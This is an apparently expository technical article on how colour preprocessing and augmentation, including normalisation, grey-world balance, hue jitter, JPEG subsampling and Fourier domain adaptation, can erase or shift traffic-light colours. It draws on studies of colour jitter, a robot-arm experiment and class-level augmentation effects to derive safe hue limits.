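Nearly every vision model receives normalised pixels. In the usual method, which PyTorch provides as a function, the software subtracts a fixed mean μ from each channel and divides by a fixed standard deviation σ. These constants come from a data set and are the same for every image:

v′ = (v − μ) / σ

Normalisation uses different constants for each channel, so the rule for hue doesn't cover it. It is still harmless because v = σv′ + μ reverses it, so two colours that differed before still differ afterwards, and a given colour always maps to the same numbers. The first layer of a network can absorb the constants into its weights.

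The deployed system has to use the same normalisation constants as in training. Many teams take theirs from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, whose means for red, green and blue are 0.485, 0.456 and 0.406 on a scale of 0 to 1. Applying these means in reverse order in the car has about the same effect as adding 20 to every pixel's red value and subtracting 20 from its blue value, on a scale of 0 to 255.

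Per-image normalisation uses statistics from the image itself, so a lamp's normalised pixel values depend on what else is in view. Per-channel standardisation applies the formula above with each image's own channel means and standard deviations. Van de Sande and colleagues show that this cancels any change in the colour of the illumination, which helps in recognising a potted plant under a yellowish bulb.

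On a tight crop of a traffic light, it can erase the signal state. Let a red lamp (230, 30, 25) fill a fraction p of a crop and a dark housing (20, 20, 20) fill the rest. Each channel then has only two values. After standardisation, the higher of two values always becomes

√((1 − p) / p)

whatever the values were. With p = 0.2, the lamp becomes (2, 2, 2) and the housing (−0.5, −0.5, −0.5). A green lamp (30, 230, 153) in the same housing also becomes (2, 2, 2). The two crops now contain identical numbers, and no model can tell them apart. Real crops keep some traces of colour in their noise and soft edges. In a full photograph the lamp is too small to affect the statistics, and the scene decides how far its colour moves.

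Grey-world white balance assumes that the average colour of a scene is grey, so it scales the red, green and blue channels until their means are equal. If a street in evening light has channel means of (140, 100, 60), the common mean is 100 and the scaling factors are 0.71, 1 and 1.67. A slightly pinkish red lamp (230, 40, 90) then becomes about (164, 40, 150), and its hue moves from 344 degrees to 307, a purple that matches no signal state.

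The correction would be right for a white wall, which reflects the evening light and takes on its colour. Van de Sande and colleagues model this situation. A traffic light makes its own light, so the evening sun barely tints it and its colour needs little correction.

Cameras estimate the colour of the scene's light and use it to white-balance each image before it enters a training pipeline, as Afifi, Hu and Liang (2024) explain in *Optimizing Illuminant Estimation in Dual-Exposure HDR Imaging*. Lamp colours in real data therefore already vary somewhat with the scene, and a mild white-balance augmentation imitates that variation. Adding a full grey-world correction removes colours that belong to the scene, such as those of brick walls or autumn leaves, and shifts the lamp's colour in the process.

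Histogram equalisation replaces each value with its rank among all the pixels, scaled to 0–255. Equalising each colour channel separately changes colours most in night scenes, where almost every pixel is dark and even a modest value ranks high. A lamp at RGB (230, 40, 30) might be at the 99.9th percentile in red, the 97th in green and the 95th in blue, so it becomes (255, 247, 242), which is almost white. Equalising only the V channel of HSV keeps the hue.

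The next table applies several of these operations to the three example pixels of the previous section.

| Operation | Red, 1.5° | Amber, 42° | Green, 160° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness × 1.5 on RGB | 2° | 60° | 174° |
| Brightness × 1.5 on V | 1.5° | 42° | 160° |
| Contrast × 1.5 around a mean of 100 | 0° | 52° | 162° |
| Gamma 0.5 | 3° | 50° | 169° |
| Gamma 2 | 0° | 30° | 147° |
| Grey-world, scene means (140, 100, 60) | 355° | 59° | 186° |

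Only gamma 2 moves one of these pixels out of its range, and that pixel is again amber. The earlier failures began with less pure colours, an orange-red and a pinkish red, so a team that checks its settings only on vivid lamps will miss them.

### Noise, blur and compression on a few pixels

Most traffic lights in driving data are tiny. In the Small Traffic Lights Dataset from Bosch (2017), the median light is about 8.6 pixels wide. Ulm University's *DriveU Traffic Light Dataset (DTLD)* includes lights at most 5 pixels wide. Operations that leave a large coloured surface intact can obscure lights this small.

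Noise that adds the same random amount to all three channels of a pixel is a shift, so it leaves hue alone. Colour noise draws a separate amount for each channel. If each amount has a standard deviation of s, the hue of a reddish or amber pixel varies with a standard deviation of roughly

(60° × s / C) × √(1 + q² + (1 − q)²), where q = (G − B) / C

A paler amber, (200, 150, 30), has the same 42.4-degree hue as the amber example but leaves room for noise at both ends of the scale. Its C is 170 and its q is 0.71. For s = 10, the hue varies by 4.4 degrees, and the border of the yellow range is 2.4 degrees away, so a single pixel falls below that border about 30 per cent of the time. Averaging over n pixels divides the variation by √n, so the average of a 3 × 3 lamp falls below the border about 6 per cent of the time, and that of a 10 × 10 lamp practically never does. A noise setting that is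 harmless for a near lamp is therefore risky for a far one in the same photograph, because the far lamp covers fewer pixels.

Blur mixes the lamp's colour with its surroundings. In *Fourier Domain Adaptation for Traffic Light Detection in Adverse Weather*, Gakhar, Guha and colleagues (2024) blurred some training images with a window of up to 7 pixels. If a 7 × 7 window averages a 3 × 3 lamp, the lamp supplies 9 of the 49 pixels, or 18 per cent of the result. In a dark grey housing (20, 20, 20), the vivid red lamp becomes (59, 22, 21), which is dim but still red. Mixing with grey is another case of av + b. Against blue sky (120, 170, 230), the lamp becomes (140, 144, 192), a greyish blue. A wide black housing prevents this mixing with the sky, but a distant housing is only a few pixels wide.

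JPEG compression blurs colour more than brightness. In its common 4:2:0 mode, it stores the brightness of every pixel but only one colour value for each block of 2 × 2 pixels. A one-pixel red lamp shares a block with three neighbours and keeps a quarter of its colour signal. With three dark grey neighbours, a lamp of (230, 30, 25) becomes (124, 74, 73). Its hue stays the same, but its saturation falls from 0.89 to 0.41. With three sky-blue neighbours, the same lamp becomes (93, 81, 124), a dull violet with a hue of 257 degrees. These figures ignore JPEG's other losses.

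Larger lamps keep more of their colour. A 3 × 3 lamp always contains exactly one complete block, so four of its nine pixels keep their full colour, four keep half and the remaining corner pixel keeps a quarter. A 2 × 2 lamp loses no colour if it lines up with a block, but each of its pixels keeps only a quarter if the lamp is one pixel off in both directions. A random crop followed by JPEG augmentation can produce either outcome from the same photograph.

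### From 12 bits to 8

Many automotive sensors record 12 bits per channel, or 4,096 levels, and most vision software is designed for 256. The Bosch data set contains its 13,427 images both as raw 12-bit data, taken through a red-clear-clear-blue filter, and as 8-bit RGB reconstructions. Bosch warns that some reconstructions contain artefacts and that their colours may look unusual. Gakhar and colleagues left the data set out of their experiments for this reason.

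*A hue-preserving tone mapping scheme based on constant-hue plane without gamut problem* (2019) attributes hue errors in such conversions to the curve that compresses the brightness range, to rounding and to clipping. All three appeared above as augmentations, but here they affect every image before training starts.

A red lamp at (3000, 900, 500) on the 12-bit scale has a hue of 10 degrees. Dividing by 16 preserves the hue but leaves a dark road nearly black. To make the road visible, a converter may divide by 4 and clip. The lamp then becomes (255, 225, 125), with a hue of 46 degrees, so red has turned to amber before any augmentation. More careful methods move colours back into range instead of clipping each channel. *A Gamut-Mapping Framework for Color-Accurate Reproduction of HDR Images* (2017) shows that reducing only the colourfulness of such pixels washes them out severely, and therefore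 adjusts lightness as well.

The clear filters also add noise, because green is calculated by subtracting two channels from a third. If all three have equal and independent noise, green has √3 times as much noise as each of them. Green is also the channel that separates red from amber.

An annotator who watched the video may have correctly labelled such a lamp "red" even though its 8-bit pixels are amber. The only way to find out how often this happens is to look at the converted images before choosing any augmentation.

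### Fourier domain adaptation

Some teams borrow the look of one set of images for another, for example to make clear-weather photographs resemble rain or fog. The method of Yang and Soatto (2020), in *FDA*, needs no trained network for this. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Low frequencies are broad gradients and high frequencies are fine detail. The method has four steps:

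1. Transform each colour channel of a labelled source image and of a target image that has the desired look.
2. Replace the source's low-frequency amplitudes with the target's.
3. Keep all the phases of the source, and with them the layout of the scene.
4. Transform back, and train on the result with the source's labels.

A parameter β sets how many frequencies are exchanged. The exchanged square is centred on the zero frequency and extends from −β to β times the image size in each direction. For each channel, the amplitude at the zero frequency is the sum of all pixel values, or the channel's mean times the number of pixels, so the new image takes on the target's mean red, green and blue. *A Fourier Transform Framework for Domain Adaptation* (2024) likewise describes amplitude as mainly carrying colour and style.

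Exchanging only the means of a warm source street, (130, 100, 70), for those of a blue target dusk, (70, 100, 130), subtracts 60 from every red value and adds 60 to every blue one. The pinkish red lamp (230, 40, 90) becomes (170, 40, 150), a purple with a hue of 309 degrees. The grey-world method gives nearly the same result by multiplying instead of adding.

The exchange can also affect the lamp itself. The highest frequency in the square has a wavelength of 1/β pixels. That is 20 pixels at β = 0.05 but less than 7 at β = 0.15, which is shorter than the width of the median light in the Bosch data.

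Yang and Soatto justify the method by arguing that rescaling an image's colours never changes what the image shows, as long as the order of the colours is kept. They tested it on outlining roads, cars, people and traffic lights in street scenes. The argument holds for this task because the "light" class does not record a light's state, so the scores do not involve lamp colour. Their best version scored 40.6 out of 100 for the overlap between predicted and true outlines of lights, against 33.1 for AdaStruct, an earlier method.

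Gakhar and colleagues applied the method to red, yellow and green lights, and presented the work at a workshop of the ICCV computer-vision conference in 2025. They merged two data sets, LISA with 38,323 images and S²TLD with 5,153. Yellow lights appear in about 3 per cent of each, so they used flips, shears, blur and changes of brightness and contrast to raise the share to 13 per cent. They added artificial rain and fog to make the target images. Four YOLO detectors then trained either on clear images or on adapted ones, and faced the rain and fog in the test. The scores are mean average precision, counting a detection as correct if its box overlaps the true one by at least half:

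| Model | No adaptation | β = 0.05 | β = 0.10 | β = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5m | 0.766 | 0.724 | 0.826 | 0.928 |
| YOLOv6m | 0.809 | 0.954 | 0.843 | 0.914 |
| YOLOv8m | 0.873 | 0.767 | 0.927 | 0.956 |
| YOLOv10n | 0.774 | 0.964 | 0.903 | 0.927 |

Every model improves at β = 0.15, the value the paper recommends. The paper describes performance as rising with β, but at β = 0.05 two models have their best scores and the other two do worse than with no adaptation. Nothing about the method explains why neighbouring versions of YOLO should react in opposite ways. The paper gives only one score per setting, so chance differences between training runs could be part of the reason.

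Yellow, the most fragile colour, also improved. With YOLOv6m at β = 0.15, the share of "yellow" detections that were correct rose from 67 to 91 per cent, which is evidence against severe damage to colour recognition. However, the paper has no table showing which colours the models confused, so the gain could come from fewer false alarms on background objects just as easily as from fewer mix-ups between red and yellow.

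The experiment was also a mild test of the colour risk, because Gakhar and colleagues made the rain and fog by editing photographs from the same two data sets, so source and target already had similar colour casts. With real photographs of dusk, tunnels or sodium street lighting, the channel means would differ much more, and the labels would still not be checked after the exchange.

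## What a model learns when colour is varied too freely

Vision models trained without colour changes fail on altered pictures that people recognise at once, so teams have a good reason to use colour jitter. But if the jitter is too wide, the model can no longer use colour to predict the label.

### Why models need some colour variation

Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, demonstrated the weakness on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They shifted the hue and saturation of each whole picture, but not the value, trying up to 1,000 random shifts until VGG16, a standard image classifier, misclassified it. Accuracy fell from 93.6 to 5.7 per cent. That is a worst-case figure, but even a single random hue shift caused errors on more than 14 per cent of the pictures. A VGG16 trained on shifted copies as well as originals scored 69.1 per cent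 under the same attack and 89.9 per cent on unaltered pictures.

The attack is a fair test because these colour shifts don't change the correct label for an object such as a cat. They would not be a fair test of reading a traffic light, because changing the light's colour can change the correct label.

Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues (2023), in *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, measured the average loss of accuracy rather than the worst case. They trained ordinary networks with and without colour jitter, then tested them on the original pictures and on copies with hues shifted by amounts spanning the whole colour wheel. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

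| Data set | No jitter, original hues | No jitter, shifted hues | Jitter, original hues | Jitter, shifted hues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers-102 | 66.8 | 13.4 | 68.8 | 68.4 |
| Stanford Cars | 76.5 | 55.6 | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.3 | 47.0 | 69.2 | 69.1 |
| ImageNet | 69.7 | 54.7 | 69.4 | 67.1 |

Colour jitter removes almost all the damage from shifted hues. On cars it also improves accuracy on the original pictures, presumably because a car's make does not depend on its paint. On the flowers, however, jitter made the network only about as robust as one given greyscale pictures. *Planckian Jitter* (2022), which proposes a gentler alternative, likewise describes the resulting colour invariance as useful for cars but harmful for birds and vegetables.

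### How hue stops being evidence

Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy loss, which is lowest when the model's output matches the frequency of each label among images that look alike. Let h be a lamp's hue after augmentation and z be everything else in the picture, such as the lamp's position in its housing. The output that minimises the loss is then P(y | h, z), the probability of each signal state y given h and z.

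If the software shifts every image by a random angle from the whole wheel, h is equally likely to take any value, whatever the true state. It then carries no information about the label, and

P(y | h, z) = P(y | z)

The best predictor ignores hue and relies on the other cues. For a nearby lamp in a visible vertical housing, position may be enough. For a distant lamp at night, the other cues provide almost no information, so the best output is the share of each state in the training set. If that set is 50 per cent red, 47 per cent green and 3 per cent amber, the model should give those three probabilities for every such lamp, even one that is plainly green.

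Lengyel and colleagues built a handwritten-digit task that shows this effect. Each digit from 0 to 9 appears in red, green or blue, and the network has to identify both digit and colour, which makes 30 classes. A digit's shape gives no clue to its colour, so a network that identified every digit correctly but guessed the colour would score 33 per cent on the balanced test set. An ordinary network scored 71.6 per cent and a greyscale one 24.2 per cent. Networks trained with colour jitter scored no higher than a deliberately colour-invariant design, which scored 29.4 per cent.

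In a variant with ten classes, Lengyel and colleagues gave each digit a typical hue and controlled how far individual examples strayed from it. Colour jitter lowered accuracy when examples stayed close to the typical hue and raised it when they strayed widely. Real traffic lights resemble the first case, because specifications confine each state to a small range of colours.

Lengyel and colleagues' best network on the 30-class task scored 91.4 per cent. It is equivariant to hue, meaning its internal features change in a known way when the hue shifts. Each filter has three copies, 120 degrees apart on the colour wheel, so what the network learns about the shape of a red 4 also helps it recognise a blue 4. The position of the response among the copies still records the colour. The design needs the same normalisation constants for all three channels, because separate constants would break the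 rotation. Lengyel and colleagues did not test it on traffic lights.

A narrower jitter range damages amber first. Take the ideal ITE hues of 0 degrees for red and 31 for amber, and suppose that the software shifts every image by up to a degrees either way, with no other cue visible:

- Below a = 15.5, the altered reds and ambers never share a hue.
- Between 15.5 and 31, some altered copies are ambiguous, but a real amber lamp still has a hue that no altered red reaches.
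- Above 31, altered reds cover the hue of real amber lamps.

In the last case, both colours are equally likely to produce a hue of 31 degrees, so only their shares in the training set matter. With 50 reds for every 3 ambers, the best predictor gives a real amber lamp a 94 per cent probability of being red. A range of ±36 degrees, as in the example code for Albumentations, is wide enough to cause this. Green is too far from red and amber in hue to be affected, so a quick check on red and green lamps would not reveal the problem.

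Leaving some images unaltered helps, but not always enough. Suppose the software shifts only half of the images, and real lamps are spread evenly within 5 degrees of their ideal hue. The unaltered ambers then fall within a 10-degree band, while a range of ±36 degrees spreads the shifted reds over about 72 degrees. At amber's own hue, the best output is still 67 per cent red. A range of ±180 degrees spreads the shifted reds thinly over the whole wheel, so amber becomes the most likely answer there, at 53 per cent. The widest range need not be the worst for amber if enough images keep their true colours.

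A model could also, in principle, keep using colour under full jitter. The software shifts every hue in the picture by the same angle, so a model could use clues such as purple leaves or a green sky to detect the shift and correct for it. Tight crops and night scenes offer few such clues. An experiment with a robot arm suggests that a model may not learn to use them even when they are available.

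### The robot arm that could not tell red from blue

Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, studied vision-language-action models, which take camera pictures and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. Coloured spotlights make these models fail, and colour jitter is an obvious defence. The researchers compared three ways of training:

- *No augmentation.*
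- *Free jitter*, with hue shifts of up to 180 degrees either way, saturation factors from 0 to 4, brightness from 0.2 to 3, contrast from 0.8 to 1.2 and sharpness from 0.5 to 1.5.
- *Fixed hue*, which they call ChromaGuard, with the same ranges for everything except hue, which stays at zero shift.

The first experiments were in simulation, using SmolVLA, a small open model, and three sets of tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. Free jitter seemed to work. Under the most harmful spotlight, the model without augmentation failed every attempt in all three sets, while the jittered model succeeded in 78.8, 93.2 and 47.2 per cent of attempts, close to its results in normal light.

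They then fed both models greyscale pictures. Success rates are in per cent:

| LIBERO tasks | No augmentation, colour | No augmentation, grey | Free jitter, colour | Free jitter, grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 81.2 | 0.0 | 79.4 | 80.1 |
| Object | 89.4 | 10.0 | 89.8 | 90.5 |
| LIBERO-10 | 58.4 | 0.0 | 50.2 | 47.8 |

The result is consistent with Watanabe and colleagues' conclusion that the jittered model had learned to discard colour, but does not prove it. LIBERO tasks rarely require telling apart two objects of the same shape by colour, so a model could succeed on grey pictures and still use colour when a task requires it. The jittered model had also been trained on nearly grey pictures, because about 6 per cent of saturation factors between 0 and 4 fall below 0.25. Grey pictures were entirely new to the other model, so its collapse may be due as much to their unfamiliarity as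 to the missing colour.

A model can also infer some colours from a grey picture. Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, collected pictures of 708 kinds of object with a typical colour, such as yellow bananas. They trained a simple classifier to predict that colour from the internal features of existing vision models, and tested it on kinds of object left out of its training. With features from one mid-sized model, DINOv2-B, the classifier chose the right colour from ten options for 77.0 per cent of objects in colour pictures and 48.6 per cent in grey ones. Always guessing the most common colour would score 14 per cent. Success on grey pictures can therefore come partly from associating an object with its usual colour, which doesn't help with traffic lights because they have no usual colour.

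Watanabe and colleagues' physical experiment gives more direct evidence. A robot arm with two cameras was told to pick up either a red or a blue ball, which differed only in colour. The models trained on 240 demonstrations, which covered every arrangement of the two balls over four starting positions. Each model then made 80 attempts in normal light and 80 under a spotlight. The researchers repeated the comparison with a second model, π0.5. The table gives success rates as percentages, with 95 per cent confidence margins. The counts of wrong balls follow from the paper's breakdown of failures.

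| Model and training | Normal light | Wrong ball, out of 80 | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, no augmentation | 78.8 ± 10.2 | 2 | 21.3 ± 10.2 |
| SmolVLA, free jitter | 48.8 ± 10.8 | 37 | 37.5 ± 11.0 |
| SmolVLA, fixed hue | 95.0 ± 7.2 | 0 | 88.8 ± 8.8 |
| π0.5, no augmentation | 47.5 ± 10.8 | 35 | 18.8 ± 9.9 |
| π0.5, free jitter | 40.0 ± 11.0 | 38 | 47.5 ± 10.8 |
| π0.5, fixed hue | 51.3 ± 10.8 | 39 | 55.0 ± 10.9 |

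With free jitter, SmolVLA took the wrong ball in 37 of 80 attempts, which is close to chance. It failed for other reasons only 4 times, compared with 15 times for the model without augmentation. Free jitter had therefore made the arm better at handling the ball but unable to choose the right one. Holding the hue fixed kept the better handling and restored the arm's ability to choose the right ball.

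For SmolVLA in normal light, the three confidence intervals do not overlap. They measure chance across attempts, however, not differences between training runs.

The model could have solved the task despite the jitter by comparing the colours of the two balls. A hue rotation moves both colours by the same angle round the colour wheel, so the blue ball stays the same distance from the red one, in the same direction, after any shift. SmolVLA did not learn to make this comparison in 100,000 training steps, which is a reason to doubt that a traffic-light model would learn to correct for a shift using the colour of the sky.

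For π0.5, the gain from fixed hue was small, and the intervals in normal light overlap heavily. This model chose almost at random even without augmentation, so hue jitter could hardly make it worse. Removing the jitter did not teach it to use colour. Watanabe and colleagues suspect its earlier training is the cause.

The arm also had an easier task, putting a single red ball into a black bin, in which colour made no difference. In 40 attempts under the spotlight, SmolVLA succeeded 67.5 per cent of the time with either form of jitter and never succeeded without jitter. A team that tested only this task would have had no reason to prefer fixed hue.

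The researchers froze SmolVLA's visual encoder, the part that turns pictures into features, during training. It therefore worked the same way under all three methods, although the paper describes free jitter as degrading it. The later layers must have learned to disregard the colour in the features. All the layers of a traffic-light detector are usually trained, so its earlier layers could lose colour information too.

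### Similar colours and narrower ranges

Red and blue are far apart on the colour wheel. In an appendix, Watanabe and colleagues also had SmolVLA choose between red and pink objects, which differ mainly in saturation and brightness. In 40 attempts under normal light, it succeeded in 65.0 per cent without augmentation, 50.0 per cent with free jitter and 82.5 per cent with fixed hue. Fixed hue did best even though it varied saturation and brightness. Under the spotlight, its success rate fell to 72.5 per cent, and the model chose the wrong colour in all 11 failures.

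Another set of tests returned to the red and blue balls and restricted the fixed-hue method further. Each variant made 40 attempts in each kind of light, against 80 for the full method:

| Variation in training | Normal light | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|
| Full fixed-hue method | 95.0 | 88.8 |
| No change of saturation | 92.5 | 87.5 |
| No change of contrast | 90.0 | 75.0 |
| No change of sharpness | 97.5 | 62.5 |
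| No change of brightness | 67.5 | 60.0 |
| Narrow saturation and brightness ranges | 82.5 | 45.0 |

None of these models took the wrong ball in normal light, so the lower scores there came from other failures. Variation in brightness mattered most in normal light, and the narrow ranges did worst under the spotlight. The results are evidence against switching off every photometric augmentation to protect colour.

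The narrow variant used saturation factors from 0.5 to 1.5 and brightness factors from 0.8 to 1.2, and appears to have kept hue fixed. The study therefore compares no hue jitter with jitter over the whole colour wheel. It did not test any range in between, including the software's default of ±18 degrees, which the researchers widened tenfold for free jitter.

### What carries over to traffic lights

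The two balls are a good analogy for a distant lamp at night, since neither shape nor position reveals the correct label. Full-wheel jitter with unchanged labels also pushes a traffic-light model to ignore hue during training. The failure would be harder to notice, because most test images also contain position cues. A model that has learned "top lamp means red" can score well on vertical signals in daylight and fail on horizontal signals, single beacons and lamps in the dark.

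The size of the effect in the robot study does not apply to the Ultralytics default for YOLO, because the study used a hue range 33 times as wide. The study is not evidence that the default makes a model colour-blind. At moderate ranges, the relevant danger is that a model confuses red with amber, which are much closer in hue than the two balls.

A hue setting of zero also protects lamps less than it protects balls. Brightness factors of up to 3, as in the robot study, can clip an orange-red lamp to yellow, which looks like amber. A red ball that clips to yellow is still easy to tell from a blue one.

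A coloured spotlight can greatly change a ball's colour but barely tints a lit traffic light, so a traffic-light model needs less tolerance of hue changes in the lamp than the robot needed for the ball.

### Good averages can hide a damaged class

Teams usually choose augmentation settings by overall accuracy, which can rise while accuracy on individual classes falls. *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) investigates earlier findings that strong augmentation reduced accuracy on some ImageNet classes by as much as 20 per cent.

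The study mainly varied cropping, not colour. Random Resized Crop cuts out a random part of a picture and enlarges it. At the common default, the part can be as small as 8 per cent of the picture's area. With that setting, a ResNet-50 classifier's average accuracy over all 1,000 classes was 76.8 per cent, against 74.7 per cent with a minimum of 60 per cent. But for the 50 classes that strong cropping hurt most, accuracy was lower with the default, at 53.9 per cent against 59.1 per cent.

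Some of the apparent damage came from ImageNet's labels. Some pairs of classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", are practically the same, and cropping made the model favour one of the two names. When Kirichenko and colleagues accepted every label that human reviewers judged plausible for a picture, no class lost more than 11 per cent, and the number that lost more than 4 per cent fell from 83 to 37. The remaining losses included real errors, such as confusing a frying pan with a wok.

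These errors arise because augmentation makes one class look like another. A tight crop of a car may show only a wheel, but its label is still "car", so the model starts to classify pictures of wheels as "car". This lowers accuracy on the wheel class, even though the faulty training images belong to the car class.

This explains why an earlier remedy failed when it removed strong cropping from the classes that had lost accuracy, as the misleading car crops stayed in place. Kirichenko and colleagues instead looked for classes that the model had begun to wrongly assign more often, like "car" in the example. For each, they chose the crop setting with the fewest errors, counting both pictures wrongly given that label and pictures of the class that the model missed. The table compares the results in per cent.

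| Cropping policy | All classes | 50 affected classes | Other 950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong for every class | 76.8 | 53.9 | 78.0 |
| Milder for every class | 74.7 | 59.1 | 75.5 |
| None for classes that lost accuracy | 76.1 | 43.0 | 77.9 |
| Adjusted for 50 classes that attract errors | 76.7 | 56.3 | 77.8 |

The adjusted policy recovers nearly half of the loss in the affected classes at almost no cost to the average.

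With traffic lights, red corresponds to the car and amber to the wheel. Hue jitter makes some red lamps look amber while they keep the label "red", so the model starts to classify real amber lamps as red. The red images need the tighter limit on jitter, because reducing it only for amber images would not be enough. In the earlier example, where every image is shifted by up to 36 degrees and lamps are within 5 degrees of their ideal hue, turning jitter off for amber images would raise the probability of amber at its own hue to only 30 per cent.

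The parallel is an inference, since Kirichenko and colleagues tested colour jitter only briefly. When they applied it at a strength of 0.1 to half of the training images, average accuracy rose by 0.1 per cent, but accuracy fell for many classes, often those that differ from a similar class in colour or texture. Stronger or more frequent jitter also lowered average accuracy.

Errors on amber lights would barely lower overall accuracy, because amber lights are so rare. They would lower mean average precision more, because it gives each class equal weight, but it does not show whether the model classified the missed amber lights as red.

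### The missing experiment

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied the strength of hue jitter on traffic-light data and measured how well the model identifies the signal state. The closest work includes *TigAug*, which turns red lamps green and green ones red but changes the label to match, so it does not test what a model learns when the label stays the same. *A Survey of Data Augmentation Techniques for Traffic Visual Elements* (Yang, Ewe and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 system by Lin and Chen that transforms colours to make new training images and classifies lights with 98.6 per cent accuracy. The system also combines several models, so that figure doesn't isolate the effect of the colour changes.

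*Detection of Traffic Lights and Status (Red, Yellow and Green) in Images* (Saucedo-Soto, Hernández-Herrera and colleagues, 2026) compared five generations of YOLO on lights from California and Mexico City. One model located the lights and another classified their state from 30,000 cropped images. All five generations reached a mean average precision of at least 0.993 for state. This shows that current detectors can distinguish the colours very well, but not how much jitter they tolerate, because augmentation was the same throughout.

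The hue jitter was probably tiny as well. Saucedo-Soto and colleagues used version 8.3.22 of the Ultralytics software, which still multiplied hue instead of adding to it, and they kept most default settings. If they kept the default for hue, an amber lamp at 42 degrees shifted by at most 0.6 degrees. The same setting in a current version can shift it by 5.4 degrees.

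## How to set limits from colour classes, light and cameras

Default colour ranges mostly suit objects whose label does not depend on colour, so a team training a traffic-light model has to set its own. It can derive limits from the hues of the lamps in its data, the physics of light, and the cameras on its vehicles.

### Class margins

The simplest limit comes from the gap in hue between neighbouring signal states. A team can find it in five steps:

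1. Collect the labelled lamps from the training images, keeping each camera model separate, and day separate from night.
2. For each lamp, average the RGB values of the lit pixels that have no channel at 255, then convert the average to a hue. Averaging hues directly goes wrong for red, because 2 and 358 degrees average to 180.
3. For each state, find the range that holds nearly all the lamps, such as the 1st to the 99th percentile. Look at the lamps outside it, since some will have wrong labels.
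4. Find the smallest gap between neighbouring ranges.
5. Keep the hue shift below half of that gap.

Suppose the reds reach up to 20 degrees and the ambers start at 35, a gap of 15 degrees. The shift can be at most half the gap, because the software moves reds up in some images and ambers down in others. Half is 7.5, so the limit is 7 whole degrees either way. Shifted reds then reach 27 degrees and shifted ambers go down to 28, so no hue appears under both labels. With a shift of 10 degrees, reds would reach 30 and ambers would go down to 25, so hues from 25 to 30 degrees would appear under both labels.

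A hue limit of 7 degrees corresponds to a setting of 0.019 in torchvision or Ultralytics. In Albumentations' *HueSaturationValue*, the nearest safe setting is 3, which equals 6 degrees. The Ultralytics training default of 5.4 degrees is within the limit, but torchvision's 18 degrees is not.

Gamma, clipping and colour noise also change hues, so hue jitter can rarely use the whole gap between two colour classes. The team should first apply all the other operations to its lamp images and measure the gap that remains. If those operations raise the top of red from 20 to 23 degrees and lower the bottom of amber from 35 to 31, the gap shrinks to 8 degrees and the hue shift has to stay below 4 degrees.

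The lower hue edge of amber is the hardest number to measure because amber lamps are rare, so extra amber lamps help more here than extra red ones. If a team has 100 amber lamps and uses the lowest hue among them as the edge, about one new amber lamp in a hundred will fall below it.

In some data, the hue ranges for red and amber overlap, as they do in Bao and colleagues' labelling rule. A team with such data cannot justify any hue jitter that leaves the labels unchanged, so it has to fix the hue shift at zero, as the robot study did.

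Margins from one kind of signal may not fit another. *Audio-Visual Traffic Light State Detection for Urban Robots* (2024) measured pedestrian lights and found greens from 150 to 200 degrees and reds from 340 to 360. Some of those greens fall outside Bao and colleagues' green range, which ends at 190. The paper suggests that pedestrian and vehicle lights may differ because of colouring, region and manufacture.

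The pedestrian lights also show that a class margin is not enough on its own. With only two colours, the smallest gap is 140 degrees, so the rule would allow shifts of almost 70 degrees. A red lamp could then turn violet without reaching green. The margin prevents state swaps, but a team also needs an outer limit so that every lamp still shows a valid state. For red, Bao and colleagues' lower limit of 320 degrees could serve, which leaves a lamp at 340 degrees only 20 degrees of room.

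### Narrow ranges for car paint

Recognising the colour of a car raises the same problem. In *Revisiting Vehicle Color Recognition in Long-Tailed Surveillance Scenarios*, Orrú, Foggiatto and colleagues (2026) used 24,945 police surveillance images from the Brazilian state of Paraná, in 13 colour classes. They shifted hue by at most 5 levels either way on the 0-to-180 scale, which is 10 degrees. They changed saturation by up to 20 levels out of 255 and value by up to 10, and a separate operation varied brightness and contrast by up to 20 per cent. They also checked altered samples by eye to make sure the colours still looked right.

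Adding this augmentation raised the average accuracy over classes from 76.7 to 77.3 per cent, while overall accuracy fell from 93.2 to 92.9. Both changes are smaller than the variation between the ten splits of the data. The augmentation also included rotation, mirroring, blur and noise, and Orrú and colleagues did not report results for a wider colour range. The result suggests that narrow colour ranges do little harm, but it doesn't show that 10 degrees is the right limit.

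In the example above, a hue shift of 10 degrees would be too much. Car colours can tolerate this shift better because the study's most common clear errors were grey cars classified as black and silver cars classified as white. These pairs differ mainly in brightness, which explains the tight limit on value. Traffic lights instead need a tight limit on hue and can have a looser one on brightness, as long as no channel clips.

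### Planckian Jitter

A class margin allows any shift within the limit, including shifts that no light source would cause. *Planckian Jitter* restricts the changes to those that occur when the light on a scene changes. It models the light as the glow of a black body, an ideal object whose colour depends only on its temperature. At 3,000 kelvin (K) the glow is orange like that of an old light bulb, near 6,500 K it resembles average daylight, and at 15,000 K it is blue like open shade. The method has four steps:

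1. Draw a temperature T between 3,000 and 15,000 K. Calculate the strength of the light at each wavelength λ from 400 to 700 nanometres with Planck's law, σ(λ) = 2πhc² / (λ⁵(e^(hc/λkT) − 1)), where h is Planck's constant, c the speed of light and k Boltzmann's constant.
2. Convert the spectrum to red, green and blue values at a fixed lightness.
3. Multiply the image's three channels by these values, assuming that the original light was white.
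4. Change the brightness and contrast.

The method was a response to the self-supervised training of the early 2020s. In that training, a network learns without labels to give two altered copies of a picture the same features, and a simple classifier then learns the labels from those features. The alterations usually included strong colour jitter and random conversion to grey, which rewarded networks for discarding colour. The table gives accuracies in per cent after training on ImageNet. The last column gives results for the combined features of two networks, one trained each way.

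| Test data | Ordinary colour jitter | Planckian Jitter | Both joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB-200) | 54.5 | 56.3 | 60.7 |
| Fruit and vegetables (VegFru) | 67.6 | 65.8 | 74.7 |
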